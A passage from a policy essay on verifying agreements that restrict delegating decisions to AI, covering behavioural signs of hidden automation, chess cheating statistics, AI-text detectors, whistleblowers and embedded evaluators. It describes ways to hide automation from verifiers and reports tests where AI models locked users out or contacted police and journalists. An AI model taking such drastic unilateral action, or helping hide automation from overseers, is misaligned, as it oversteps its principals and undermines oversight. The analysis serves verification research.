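But if a "yes" automatically triggered sanctions or ended the agreement, the inspector's output would settle a major decision, which is the kind of delegation the agreement is meant to restrict. Even if an official in B's government had to approve the sanctions first, the approval would be nominal, because the official would have only the "yes" to go on and could not check it against A's records.

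The human assessors at the neutral site can read the evidence, so B should act on an accusation from the AI inspector only after they confirm it. A finding of compliance normally ends the inquiry, so the assessors should also review a random share of those findings, perhaps one in ten, without knowing the inspector's answer.

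## Detecting hidden automation from outside

If A gives an AI inspector no records, or B suspects the records are false, B can still watch how A behaves. Software that makes decisions often leaves a behavioural signature, an outward pattern such as speed or volume that suggests machines are deciding.

| Sign | Where B might notice it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses faster than a person could manage | The time between an event and A's reaction | Officers agreed on the response in advance |
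| Steady output around the clock | Times on letters and transactions | Night shifts, or a program that sends out the day's decisions overnight |
| Uniform wording or choices | Letters that customers share | A template or a detailed rulebook |
| Identical errors across offices | Complaints and appeals | A mistake in a shared database |
| Simultaneous change after a model update | Decisions before and after the update | A new policy that began the same day |
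| Too few staff for the volume | Budgets, job advertisements and counts of decisions | Contractors whom B has not counted |

Identical errors are probably the most telling sign of hidden automation, because officers in 40 branches rarely start making the same odd mistake in the same week. If all 40 branches closed the accounts of customers with an apostrophe in their surname, B would have good reason to suspect a single program. Even then, the source might be a faulty shared database that misled 40 attentive officers.

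Speed and numbers may give more evidence of hidden automation in war. Altmann gives two signs that an army may be breaking a ban on autonomous weapons: reactions that seem too fast for a human, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control. If 60 groups of drones attack different targets within one minute, and A's unit has eight control stations, the operators would have had about eight seconds for each group. Kallenborn cautions that drones following preprogrammed GPS routes could look much the same. He suggests watching how the drones react to outside events, since drones on a fixed route would not adapt.

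### The staffing bound

The staffing bound is the longest average time that A's reviewers could have spent on each decision. If *S* reviewers each work *H* hours a month and together handle *N* decisions in that month, the bound is 60*SH*/*N* minutes.

A reviewer might have 140 working hours a month after holidays and meetings. Twenty reviewers have 2,800 hours for A's 10,000 decisions, or 16.8 minutes per decision. Two reviewers have 280 hours, or 1.7 minutes per decision. If a proper review takes ten minutes, two reviewers could have properly reviewed at most 1,680 of the decisions, however they divided their time.

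B could estimate the number of reviewers from budgets, published salaries, job advertisements and staff profiles on networking sites. It could estimate the number of decisions from the outside ledgers described earlier or from the reference numbers on A's letters. Suppose A numbers its closure letters from 1 each month, and B obtains a random sample of 19 from one month. If the highest number in the sample is 9,500, the best estimate of that month's total is 9,500 × 20/19 − 1, or 9,999, with a typical error of about 500. Allied statisticians used much the same method to estimate German tank production from serial numbers during the Second World War.

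Because both estimates are uncertain, B should calculate the bound with the figures most favourable to A. If B thinks A has between one and four reviewers and makes between 8,000 and 12,000 decisions, the most favourable combination, four reviewers and 8,000 decisions, still allows only 4.2 minutes per decision. A mistake in B's count would have to be large to change the conclusion. For a secret headquarters, B would have little public data and would depend mainly on its intelligence services.

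The bound can show that there are too few reviewers, but not that the reviewers are barely reviewing. Twenty officers who approve each file in ten seconds and spend the rest of the month on other work would pass.

### Engine help in chess

Chess officials also have to infer machine help from behaviour. Chess programs play far better than any human, and a player with a hidden phone can copy their moves. The international chess federation's *Fair Play Regulations* (FIDE, 2024) approve one statistical method for detecting this, developed by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan.

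Regan's model estimates, for each position *i*, the probability *r*ᵢ that an honest player of a given rating would choose the engine's favourite move. If *m*ᵢ is 1 when the player chose that move and 0 otherwise, the main test calculates

*z* = (Σ*m*ᵢ − Σ*r*ᵢ) / √(Σ*r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)).

If an honest player would match the engine half the time, the expected number of matches over 100 moves is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A player with 65 matches has a *z* of 3, and an honest player would score that high about once in 741 tries. The full method combines this test with two others, one of which measures how bad the player's mistakes were.

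In *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, Regan (2025) reports that when a chess player looks suspicious, the full test usually shows that the best moves in their positions were unusually obvious. The player's score then falls, often into the normal range. B would need to adjust for the difficulty of cases in a similar way before treating agreement with an AI system as suspicious, because competent officers and good software will agree on most easy cases.

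The same score is also stronger evidence of cheating online than in person, because cheating is more common online. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in person, and between one in 50 and one in 100 online. Honest players reach a *z* of 4 about once in 30,000 tries. At the lower cheating rates, the odds that a player with that score cheated are therefore about 300 to 1 online but only about 3 to 1 in person. FIDE accordingly presumes cheating above 4.25 online and above 5.00 in person, unless the player rebuts the presumption. A score of 2.50 counts only as support for other evidence.

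High scores also occur by chance when officials check many players. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, a presentation on the method, calculates that with about 1,000 performances a week, some honest player will reach a *z* of 4 about once every six months. If B tested 200 of A's offices every month, or 2,400 tests a year, it could expect about three *z* scores above 3 each year even if every office complied.

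Repeated monitoring needs a test that accounts for the growing chance of a false alarm. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) proposes a running score that rises after surprising games and falls after ordinary ones, and flags players whose score reaches 100. If the model of honest play is right, an honest player has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts.

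In simulated matches of up to 60 games, the test raised no alarms in 400 honest matches. It caught 98 per cent of matches with blatant help, and half of its detections took no more than 14 games. It caught 46 per cent of matches with moderate help and almost none with subtle help. These results may overstate the method's accuracy, because the simulated cheats differed from honest players in exactly the pattern that the test is designed to detect.

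A player could also use an engine only in the hardest positions and play slightly worse elsewhere. Turk and Polson prove that this can leave averages, including Regan's *z*, unchanged. Their own test looks for good moves clustered just after difficult positions. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that a few well-timed engine moves can have a disproportionate effect on results. Similarly, A could delegate only its 100 most urgent decisions and look normal on every monthly average, so B should examine the urgent decisions separately.

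### Accounts that only looked automated

Tools for detecting automation can mislead researchers who have no known cases to check the results against, as research on social media bots shows. Many studies of Twitter relied on Botometer, a machine-learning tool that scores how much an account resembles a bot. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) closely inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots, and found none that were automated accounts used by malicious actors to manipulate opinion.

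Detectors can also miss bots. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) reports that a classifier trained on 1.5 million accounts and 22 classes of bot could not identify new classes. A detector that B trained on last year's AI systems might fail in the same way when A changes its model.

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) finds that large groups of coordinated accounts are more likely to attract notice than a single sophisticated bot. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) describes a system called DeBot that detects such groups by looking for accounts whose activity is highly correlated. B could likewise compare A's offices with one another. If 40 offices that handle unrelated customers all became stricter within the same hour, B could notice this without a model of a typical officer, but it would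 still have to rule out an instruction from head office as the cause.

### How much text AI wrote

Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection of text AI wrote without deciding who wrote each document. They check how often a detector flags text from before modern chatbots, which gives its false-alarm rate, and how often it catches text that they know AI produced. In the simplest version, if the detector flags a share *f* of documents, has a false-alarm rate *a* and catches a share *d* of AI text, the estimated AI share is

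(*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*).

If a detector catches 80 per cent of AI text, wrongly flags 2 per cent of human text and flags 14 per cent of A's letters, AI wrote about 15 per cent of the letters.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a more elaborate population method on text up to September 2024. In text from before ChatGPT's release, the method wrongly attributed about 1.5 per cent of complaint text and 2 to 3 per cent of company press releases to AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for the errors of two detectors and extended the estimates to August 2026.

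| Collection | Sample | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
| US consumers' financial complaints | 687,241 complaints | About 18% of text, 2024 |
| Company press releases | 537,413 releases | Up to 24% of text, 2024 |
| UN press releases | 15,919 releases | About 14% of text, 2024 |
| Public web pages | 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 | About 24% of pages, August 2026 |
| Pages on .com sites | Part of the same sample | 29.5% of pages, August 2026 |
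| Pages on .gov sites | Part of the same sample | 5.8% of pages, August 2026 |

The web figures count pages that AI wrote or edited. Liang and colleagues found that growth had levelled off by 2024, but Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of such web pages has since risen by about eight percentage points a year. The two studies cover different kinds of text, so they may not conflict.

Detectors can perform very differently across languages, which matters when the rivals use different languages. One of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15 per cent of AI text in a non-English benchmark, so they used it only on English pages.

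*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) applied Pangram, a commercial detector, to 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. Pangram flagged almost nothing from 2021, but in early 2026 it flagged an average of 5 per cent of the text in the American documents and 7 per cent in the Chinese ones, with widely overlapping margins of error. Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The higher averages included 13 per cent for China's internet regulator, 11 per cent for its science ministry and 10 per cent for *Military Review*, a US Army journal.

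Pangram's maker partly funded this pilot study, and there has been little independent testing of the detector in Chinese. Atkinson and O'Bryan do not think a change in scores would justify strong conclusions by itself. They suggest using it to choose which sources to examine through interviews, procurement records and closer reading. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found a net increase of 9.8 per cent in US federal court complaints with features typical of AI drafting, such as sentences of even length, but treats this only as a proxy for AI use.

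The larger difficulty is that an agreement on delegation restricts who makes a decision, while a text detector only tests who wrote the letter. An officer at one bank might study a file, decide to close the account and ask a model to draft the letter. Another bank might let software make every decision and send a letter that a lawyer wrote in 2015. A text detector would flag the compliant bank and clear the other one. B would learn more from changes in the reasons given in the letters, especially if several offices changed their reasons just after a model update.

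### Adding up weak signs

Weak signs of delegation prove little individually but can add up. A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a sign appears when a party is delegating than when it is complying. Suppose 60 per cent of delegating parties send letters with unusually uniform wording, but only 20 per cent of complying parties do. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.20, or 3.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is delegating, or odds of 1 to 9. If uniform wording has a likelihood ratio of 3, seeing it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. If B also sees fast decisions and a sudden change across offices, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise to 27 to 9, a probability of 75 per cent. This assumes the three signs are independent of each other both when A is delegating and when it isn't.

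But a new case-management system could cause all three signs at once by inserting standard wording, saving officers time and going live everywhere on the same day. If the three signs always appear together, the second and third provide no evidence beyond the first.

| Signs seen | Probability if independent | Probability if they always appear together |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 50% | 25% |
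| Three | 75% | 25% |
| Five | 96% | 25% |

Treating one piece of evidence as five independent pieces would turn a modest suspicion into near-certainty. Regan illustrates this mistake with floods. One storm can explain why 100 neighbouring houses all flooded, but 100 houses flooding in different places would be an extremely unlikely coincidence. Moves within a chess game are also slightly dependent on one another, so he lowers his *z*-scores by 10 to 15 per cent.

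B can reduce the risk by choosing signs with different possible causes. A case-management system might explain both the wording and the speed of A's letters, but it would not explain why three branches rejected the same valid passport. B should also consider which signs a complying party would show if it had just bought new software, and count those signs together as one.

### Added delays and permitted advice

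A cheater who knows what B is looking for can hide some of the signs. A's software could hold each decision for a random 10 to 20 minutes, release letters only between nine and five, and vary the wording. This would cost a bank almost nothing, and the bank would still save the reviewers' wages. Paraphrasing can also defeat text detectors, as Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge. B could keep some of its tests secret, but it would probably have to reveal them to convince anyone else of a violation.

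Some signs of automation are harder to hide than others. An army that slows its drones to human speed gives up much of the advantage of delegating to them, so checking reaction times would limit the benefit of cheating even if it caught no one. Staffing is another sign. If properly reviewing every decision, at ten minutes each, would take twelve reviewers and a party to the agreement has only two, it would need to hire ten more or pretend that existing clerks did the reviewing. The other party might expose the pretence if it could find out what those clerks actually did.

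Hidden automation is harder to detect when an agreement lets officers consult AI. Chess tournament rules forbid all help from engines, so an unusual number of engine moves counts against a player. But a careful officer who is allowed to consult AI may read a recommendation, check the evidence and agree. The decision, and perhaps the decision letter, will then look the same as if a program had produced it. A change in the model may also change the decisions in both cases, whether an officer reviews the recommendations or a program decides alone.

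This makes many signs nearly useless. If 95 per cent of delegating parties use uniform wording, but so do 90 per cent of complying parties that take AI advice, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06. Three independent signs of that strength would raise B's suspicion only from 10 to just under 12 per cent. Response times and the staffing bound are more useful because they concern whether a human had time to judge the advice.

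B also lacks much of what the chess method relies on. Regan can run a standard engine himself, knows the players' ratings and has tested his model in millions of trials. A's model may be secret, and B may never have seen how A's officers decide without it. B's likelihood ratios would therefore be rough estimates, at least until B had studied organisations whose working methods it knew.

### Asking for an inspection

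Behavioural evidence can justify an inspection even when it is far too weak to justify a finding of breach, because a needless inspection does less harm than a false accusation. Suppose a missed violation would harm B nine times as much as a needless inspection. Requesting an inspection then makes sense once the probability of a violation exceeds 10 per cent. The three signs in the earlier example put the probability above that threshold whether they are independent (75 per cent) or always appear together (25 per cent). Both figures are far below the 99 to 99.9 per cent confidence that FIDE's rules associate with a judgment against a player.

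Altmann gives his two battlefield signs the same limited role. They would prompt a request for the sealed record of the attack, and that record would be the evidence. For a bank, B could request staff rosters, screen logs and the files for a specified group of closures. A might have a legitimate explanation, such as a contractor with 30 reviewers whom B had not counted.

A rival could abuse such requests to disrupt A's work or learn its secrets. The agreement could limit the number of requests and require B to specify the sign of automation it had seen, the period in question and the innocent explanations it had considered. FIDE can also penalise players who make manifestly unfounded accusations, including those based only on someone playing better than their rating. The parties could adopt a similar rule, so that B could not demand an inspection merely because A had become faster or more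 accurate.

The staffing bound can establish a breach when A supplies the figures itself. If the agreement requires at least ten minutes of human review per decision, and A declares two reviewers with 140 hours each and 10,000 decisions, the declaration shows that A broke the rule. If B has only estimated those figures, it should ask A for the real ones before accusing it.

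## Using interviews, resident inspectors and whistleblowers

A's officers know how long they spend on each file, as do their managers, the engineers who maintain the software and perhaps the clerk who draws up the rota. B can only estimate it from outside. Personnel-based verification uses whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work to try to obtain this information. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively cheap and quick to start because they do not depend on new hardware. Their effectiveness is unclear, however, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

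### The defectors who exposed Biopreparat

The strongest precedent comes from biological weapons. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the convention banning them. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how the Soviet leadership then created an organisation, later known as Biopreparat, to hide weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. Civilian research never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of its 52 sites. At its height, Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people, and the defence ministry's own biological facilities perhaps another 15,000.

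Western governments did not grasp the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. He had started planning his escape the year before but had to wait until he was first allowed to travel abroad. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992.

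The visits alone would have settled little. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) reports that every site the teams visited in Russia could also have served peaceful purposes. The teams saw aerosol test chambers, production lines in hardened buildings and stricter containment than the current work required, but found no "smoking gun". Kelly calls the defectors' information crucial to reaching definite conclusions. One defector, Alibekov, had taken part in earlier visits on the Soviet side and could confirm that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors. Iraq similarly denied its biological weapons programme until an important defector described it.

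Inspectors would find it hard to tell by looking at an office whether it delegates decisions to AI. The desks, screens and software are the same whether officers study the files or approve them unread, so an insider's account could be more useful than a tour of the building.

The precedent is discouraging in other ways. The programme had run for about 15 years before Pasechnik left. Afterwards, Russia kept the visitors out of its military sites and defined each site in legal terms, which excluded suspicious buildings next door. The visits ended without establishing whether Russia was complying.

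### Giving staff a safe way to report

A whistleblower may work for a state that controls the phones, the cameras and the police. Baker and colleagues point out that tools such as Tor, a network for anonymous communication, do not protect someone whose screen is on camera or whose computer the state has compromised. They suggest that employees talk to the verifier in person, in a building the verifier has secured. If only whistleblowers went there, the state would know who they were, so the agreement would require the state to send relevant employees regularly, and all visits would last equally long.

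During the visit, an employee could check what A has declared. For example, an officer might read that she reviewed 38 files on 4 March and spent 11 minutes on each. Baker and colleagues describe a simple arrangement in which A puts its declarations on a personal computer, and a representative of each side supervises the room without being able to see the screen. B takes only a hash, which it uses to confirm that the officer read the same declaration that A submitted elsewhere. She can then report that a figure is false without handing over any files.

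A might send impostors instead of its real reviewers. B could check for this by looking up the visitors' careers and asking them about their work. Any of the impostors could also expose the deception.

To protect A's secrets, each visitor could answer only yes or no, as human assessors would at a neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues consider a version in which a neutral site adds up the answers before either side sees them, so B might learn only that three of 40 visitors had reported a violation. They also mention offering whistleblowers and their families permanent refuge in a country allied with neither side.

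Paying whistleblowers could encourage reports too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information contributes to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also attract false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the verifier can confirm an allegation independently.

Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about whistleblower programmes. A could hide the violation from everyone who visits the neutral site, give the sensitive work to loyal people, or privately threaten employees' relatives. B has no practical way to confirm that A has made no threats. They conclude that these programmes can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in armed forces or secret government projects. That seems right for a targeting headquarters, but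 the programmes could still help in banks and benefits offices, where staff usually have no security clearance and can find another job.

### Interviews and intelligence

An interview can expose a violation that an employee meant to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency interviews staff at declared nuclear sites. Under an AI agreement, one party could interview the other party's reviewers separately and compare their answers with the decision records.

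Questions about particular cases would probably work best. B might ask why an officer refused one closure, whom she phoned about another, and what the AI's summary left out of the file. An officer who studied 38 files yesterday should remember something about several of them. One who approved them in a batch would have to invent details, which the log might contradict. A could coach its staff, but could not easily cover every case if B chose recent decisions on the day of the interview.

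The parties would have to agree on what interviewers could ask, since a targeting officer who explains one decision may reveal how the army gathers intelligence. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because they could be abused.

Intelligence services can gather evidence without the cooperation of the party they are monitoring. Baker and colleagues note that the nuclear agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than its own work. Countries with weaker services could rely on stronger ones. In an agreement between the United States and China, for example, a third country might trust each to watch the other. Intelligence is harder to use as proof, because showing the evidence can reveal how a service obtained it. The verifying party can still use it to decide where to send inspectors,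 as Britain and the United States did in Russia.

### How many insiders it takes

If *n* people know about a violation and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report follows the same formula as the sampling of attack records:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
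| 300 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |

Whistleblowing is better suited to agreements about building large AI models, because many people work on each model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Delegated decisions may involve far fewer people. In the running example, carefully reviewing 10,000 decisions a month takes about twelve people. If each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is 11 per cent. If A has replaced them with two people who click "approve", the chance falls to 2 per cent, although managers and engineers may also know and could report it.

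The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the Soviet programme suggests it can be far too high. If Pasechnik was the only informant among 65,000 employees in about 15 years, 300 people reporting at the same rate would give a 0.5 per cent chance of a report. If only a tenth of the employees knew what the programme was for, the chance would be about 4.5 per cent. Other informants may have remained secret. Soviet scientists also had no protected channel for reporting, so a good reporting programme could raise *p* well above the Soviet rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

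The formula also applies to false reports. If each of 300 employees at a compliant bank has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a false allegation, the chance of at least one is 26 per cent. A single report should therefore lead to an inspection before anyone treats it as proof.

Reports are not independent, because the same fear or culture affects everyone in an organisation. Suppose there is an even chance that A has intimidated all its staff, so that nobody would report, or none of them, so that each would have a 2 per cent chance of reporting. Each insider's average chance of reporting is then 1 per cent, but 300 insiders give only a 50 per cent chance of at least one report, compared with 95 per cent if they acted independently. Adding more insiders would hardly help, because they would all stay silent if A had intimidated its staff. Several reports can also come from one rumour, so B should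 ask what each person saw for themselves.

### When automation removes the witnesses

Delegating decisions to AI leaves fewer people who can report the delegation. Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken personnel-based verification of AI development for the same reason, though they think some people would remain as leaders, data centre staff and overseers.

A can also choose which insiders to keep. Suppose 60 of 300 insiders would each report with a probability of 5 per cent, and the other 240 never would. The chance of at least one report is about 95 per cent. If A automates most of the work and keeps 30 people at random, about six of the potential reporters stay and the chance falls to about 26 per cent. If A instead keeps 30 of the 240 who would never report, the chance falls to zero.

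A small staff also makes it harder for a whistleblower to stay anonymous. If someone reports a violation, A has 300 suspects when 300 people visit the neutral building, but only two when two reviewers are left.

However, people who lose their jobs have less to fear from their former employer. If A dismisses ten of its twelve reviewers and each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 65 per cent, much higher than when all twelve worked there. The agreement could give departing employees a final visit to the neutral building and forbid severance contracts that restrict what they say on that visit.

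This protection is real but temporary, because former reviewers can describe only what they saw before they left. A could move them to other jobs instead of dismissing them, and an office that used AI from its first day would have no former reviewers. B would also have to consider whether a dismissed employee wanted revenge.

The shrinking headcount is also a clue, and it lasts longer. If the number of reviewers falls from twelve to two while the number of decisions stays the same, the staffing bound shows that the two cannot be reviewing every file properly. An agreement could require A to report and explain every reduction. A could weaken the clue by keeping ten idle reviewers on the payroll, but it would then save nothing on their wages and retain ten possible witnesses.

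### Inspectors who live on site

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one at Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant for up to 13 years to watch the exits for banned missiles. Harack and colleagues see the treaty as evidence that rivals can accept inspectors even at very sensitive sites if they negotiate the rules in enough detail.

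Inspectors can watch for missiles at a factory gate, but a bank's decisions to close accounts go out over a computer network, so resident inspectors at a bank would have to sit where the reviewers work. Without reading the files, they could count the reviewers and see whether the reviewers opened files, telephoned customers and argued about difficult cases. One inspector might be enough for a room of twelve reviewers.

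Permanent inspectors would also give A less opportunity to prepare. In Russia, the British and American teams gave about 24 hours' notice, and Kelly reports that the government sites they visited had clearly prepared. A bank that followed the rules only in front of resident inspectors would have to follow them every working day, which would take as much work as complying. The bank could still run a second system elsewhere, so B would need to check that the number of closures the office handled matched the bank's total.

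An army would find resident inspectors much harder to accept, because they would learn where its headquarters was and when it was busy. Companies may object too. Russia insisted on return visits to Western sites, including two belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to America's rejection of a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001. If the United States wanted inspectors in Chinese AI companies, American companies would probably have to admit Chinese inspectors. Governments should consult their own companies before promising access.

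### Citizens' reports and the law

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament, proposed that the whole population help verify a nuclear disarmament treaty. In a text on the Los Alamos Study Group's website, he suggested that citizens report attempted violations in their own country to an international authority. He thought this "societal verification" would work only if reporting was both a right and a civic duty. The reports are meant to expose a state that secretly builds only a few bombs, which inspections might miss.

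Few citizens could observe delegation to AI directly, but those affected by the decisions might notice signs of it. For example, a customer might send proof of an obvious mistake to a bank and receive the same standard refusal three times. Thousands of reports of such cases could help B decide where to investigate, though they would not show whether a person had read the letters. A right to report helps little if the government punishes people for using it.

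Existing law in some countries does part of what Rotblat wanted. The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation, requires most employers with at least 50 workers to provide an internal channel, and lets workers go directly to the authorities. It leaves the protection of classified information to national law, so it would do little for an officer at a military headquarters. Reports about poor human oversight will also have limited legal effect until the Act's postponed duties on high-risk systems apply.

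California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the Act, but it protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that managers approved every experiment proposed by AI agents might not qualify, either because of her job or because no catastrophe seemed likely. An agreement on delegation would need to protect anyone who reports that software is making a covered decision, whatever their job and even if no one has been harmed. It would also need to protect people who report to a foreign verifier, since a government might otherwise prosecute them for espionage.

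### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to arrange something similar to resident inspectors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. With that access, they could ask who approved an experiment and what that person had read before approving it.

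Little progress had been made by mid-October. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit organisations that would use their own funding.

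The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

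To protect trade secrets, the parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work. But an engineer would be less likely to admit that nobody reads the AI's proposals with a colleague from head office in the room. Private conversations of equal length, as in the whistleblower scheme, would be better.

Events at OpenAI show why staff might hesitate even without an observer. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Whoever is right, employees who believe Balesni and Korbak are less likely to report anything.

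Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about a model outside the test setting. Evaluators studying delegation could avoid part of this problem by watching ordinary work for months instead of inventing test scenarios.

A competitor would still have little reason to trust an evaluator if the inspected company had chosen it, paid it and perhaps edited its report. Under the missile treaty, each side sent its own inspectors, and the host could not rewrite their findings. Rival AI companies could come closer to this by paying evaluators from a common fund and letting each company choose its rival's evaluator from an agreed list. They could also guarantee every evaluator the right to publish, without the inspected company's approval, one sentence stating whether people made the covered decisions.

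### AI agents as informants

If AI agents replace most of the staff, the agents may be the only ones left to notice a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement might require developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them.

In tests, AI models have sometimes reported wrongdoing, but not reliably. In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4 model, when given suitable tools and told to act boldly, often responded to serious wrongdoing in test scenarios by locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. Later that year, Anthropic tested models from several developers, and some tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as a company releasing clean water into the sea. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that the two companies announced in August 2025 that they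 had also examined each other's models for whistleblowing. All these models are now old, so the results show that models can report wrongdoing, but not how newer ones would judge a case of nominal review.

Neither rival would have much reason to trust the agents' reports. A trains or configures its own agents, so B would not be much reassured if they reported no violations. If B supplied the agents, A would suspect them of spying or inventing violations. An agent might also mistake a lawful shortcut for a breach. Even at one false report per 1,000 decisions, A's 10,000 decisions a month would produce ten false reports.

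There are good reasons not to build such agents at all. An agent that can send messages to a foreign verifier can also send secrets, and a hacker who took control of it could use the same channel to get data out of A's systems. Employees who knew that their software might report them might stop asking it honest questions about the rules. And an agent that decided on its own when to accuse its owner would be exercising the sort of authority that the agreement reserves for people.

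A narrower design would avoid some of these dangers. The agent could record a concern in a sealed log inside A's network, and a resident inspector or human assessor would read it and decide whether to act. A might train its agents never to record anything, but Baker and colleagues point out that A would need people to do this training, and any of them could report it.

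## Judging compliance when cheating is gradual

B may learn from logs, interviews and tests that software settled some of A's decisions without real human control. B then has to judge whether there were enough of these decisions to matter, and how to respond. That is easy if A dismisses all its reviewers in one week, but much harder if A leaves a few more decisions to software every month, because no month looks very different from the one before.

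### How much certainty arms control has demanded

The best-known standard comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator who testified to the Senate about the 1987 missile treaty. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes his test, which requires the United States to detect any militarily significant breach of the treaty's limits in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Nitze called this "effective verification", and it is much the same as adequate verification. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes it as the standard the United States has applied in the past.

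Nitze's test allows violations too small to matter. In 1992 Secretary of State James A. Baker III repeated the test to senators considering another treaty, but added that verification should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Gradually delegating authority to AI would be such a pattern.

Other officials have wanted something closer to certainty. In 2010 the Senate debated New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. According to The Washington Times (2010), the former State Department official Robert Joseph said its verification rules left "significant gaps", while Senator Carl Levin called the treaty "verifiable". A former Senate intelligence aide, writing for the think tank NIPP (2020), still found the Republican critique of those rules instructive. Both sides could be right by their own standards, since a treaty can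 have gaps too small to hide anything important.

Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They leave negotiators to decide how much certainty is required, and ask what a verifier should think if a perfect system covers only 80 per cent of a rival's computing hardware. If B could perfectly check 80 per cent of A's 10,000 monthly decisions, A could still delegate the other 2,000 to AI. That might be tolerable if the decisions were about closing bank accounts, but not if they were about approving strikes. The Arms Control Association (2010) likewise argues that only the limits in a treaty can justify its verification rules.

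The International Atomic Energy Agency quantifies what counts as a significant violation. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, and the agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its traditional timeliness goals are to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and a year for uranium that still needs enriching. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

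The agency also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity within a short time, from protracted diversion, in which the state takes that quantity little by little over an accounting period, often about a year. An inspector might dismiss each small loss as measurement error, so the agency has to consider the total.

### Why delegation is harder to measure

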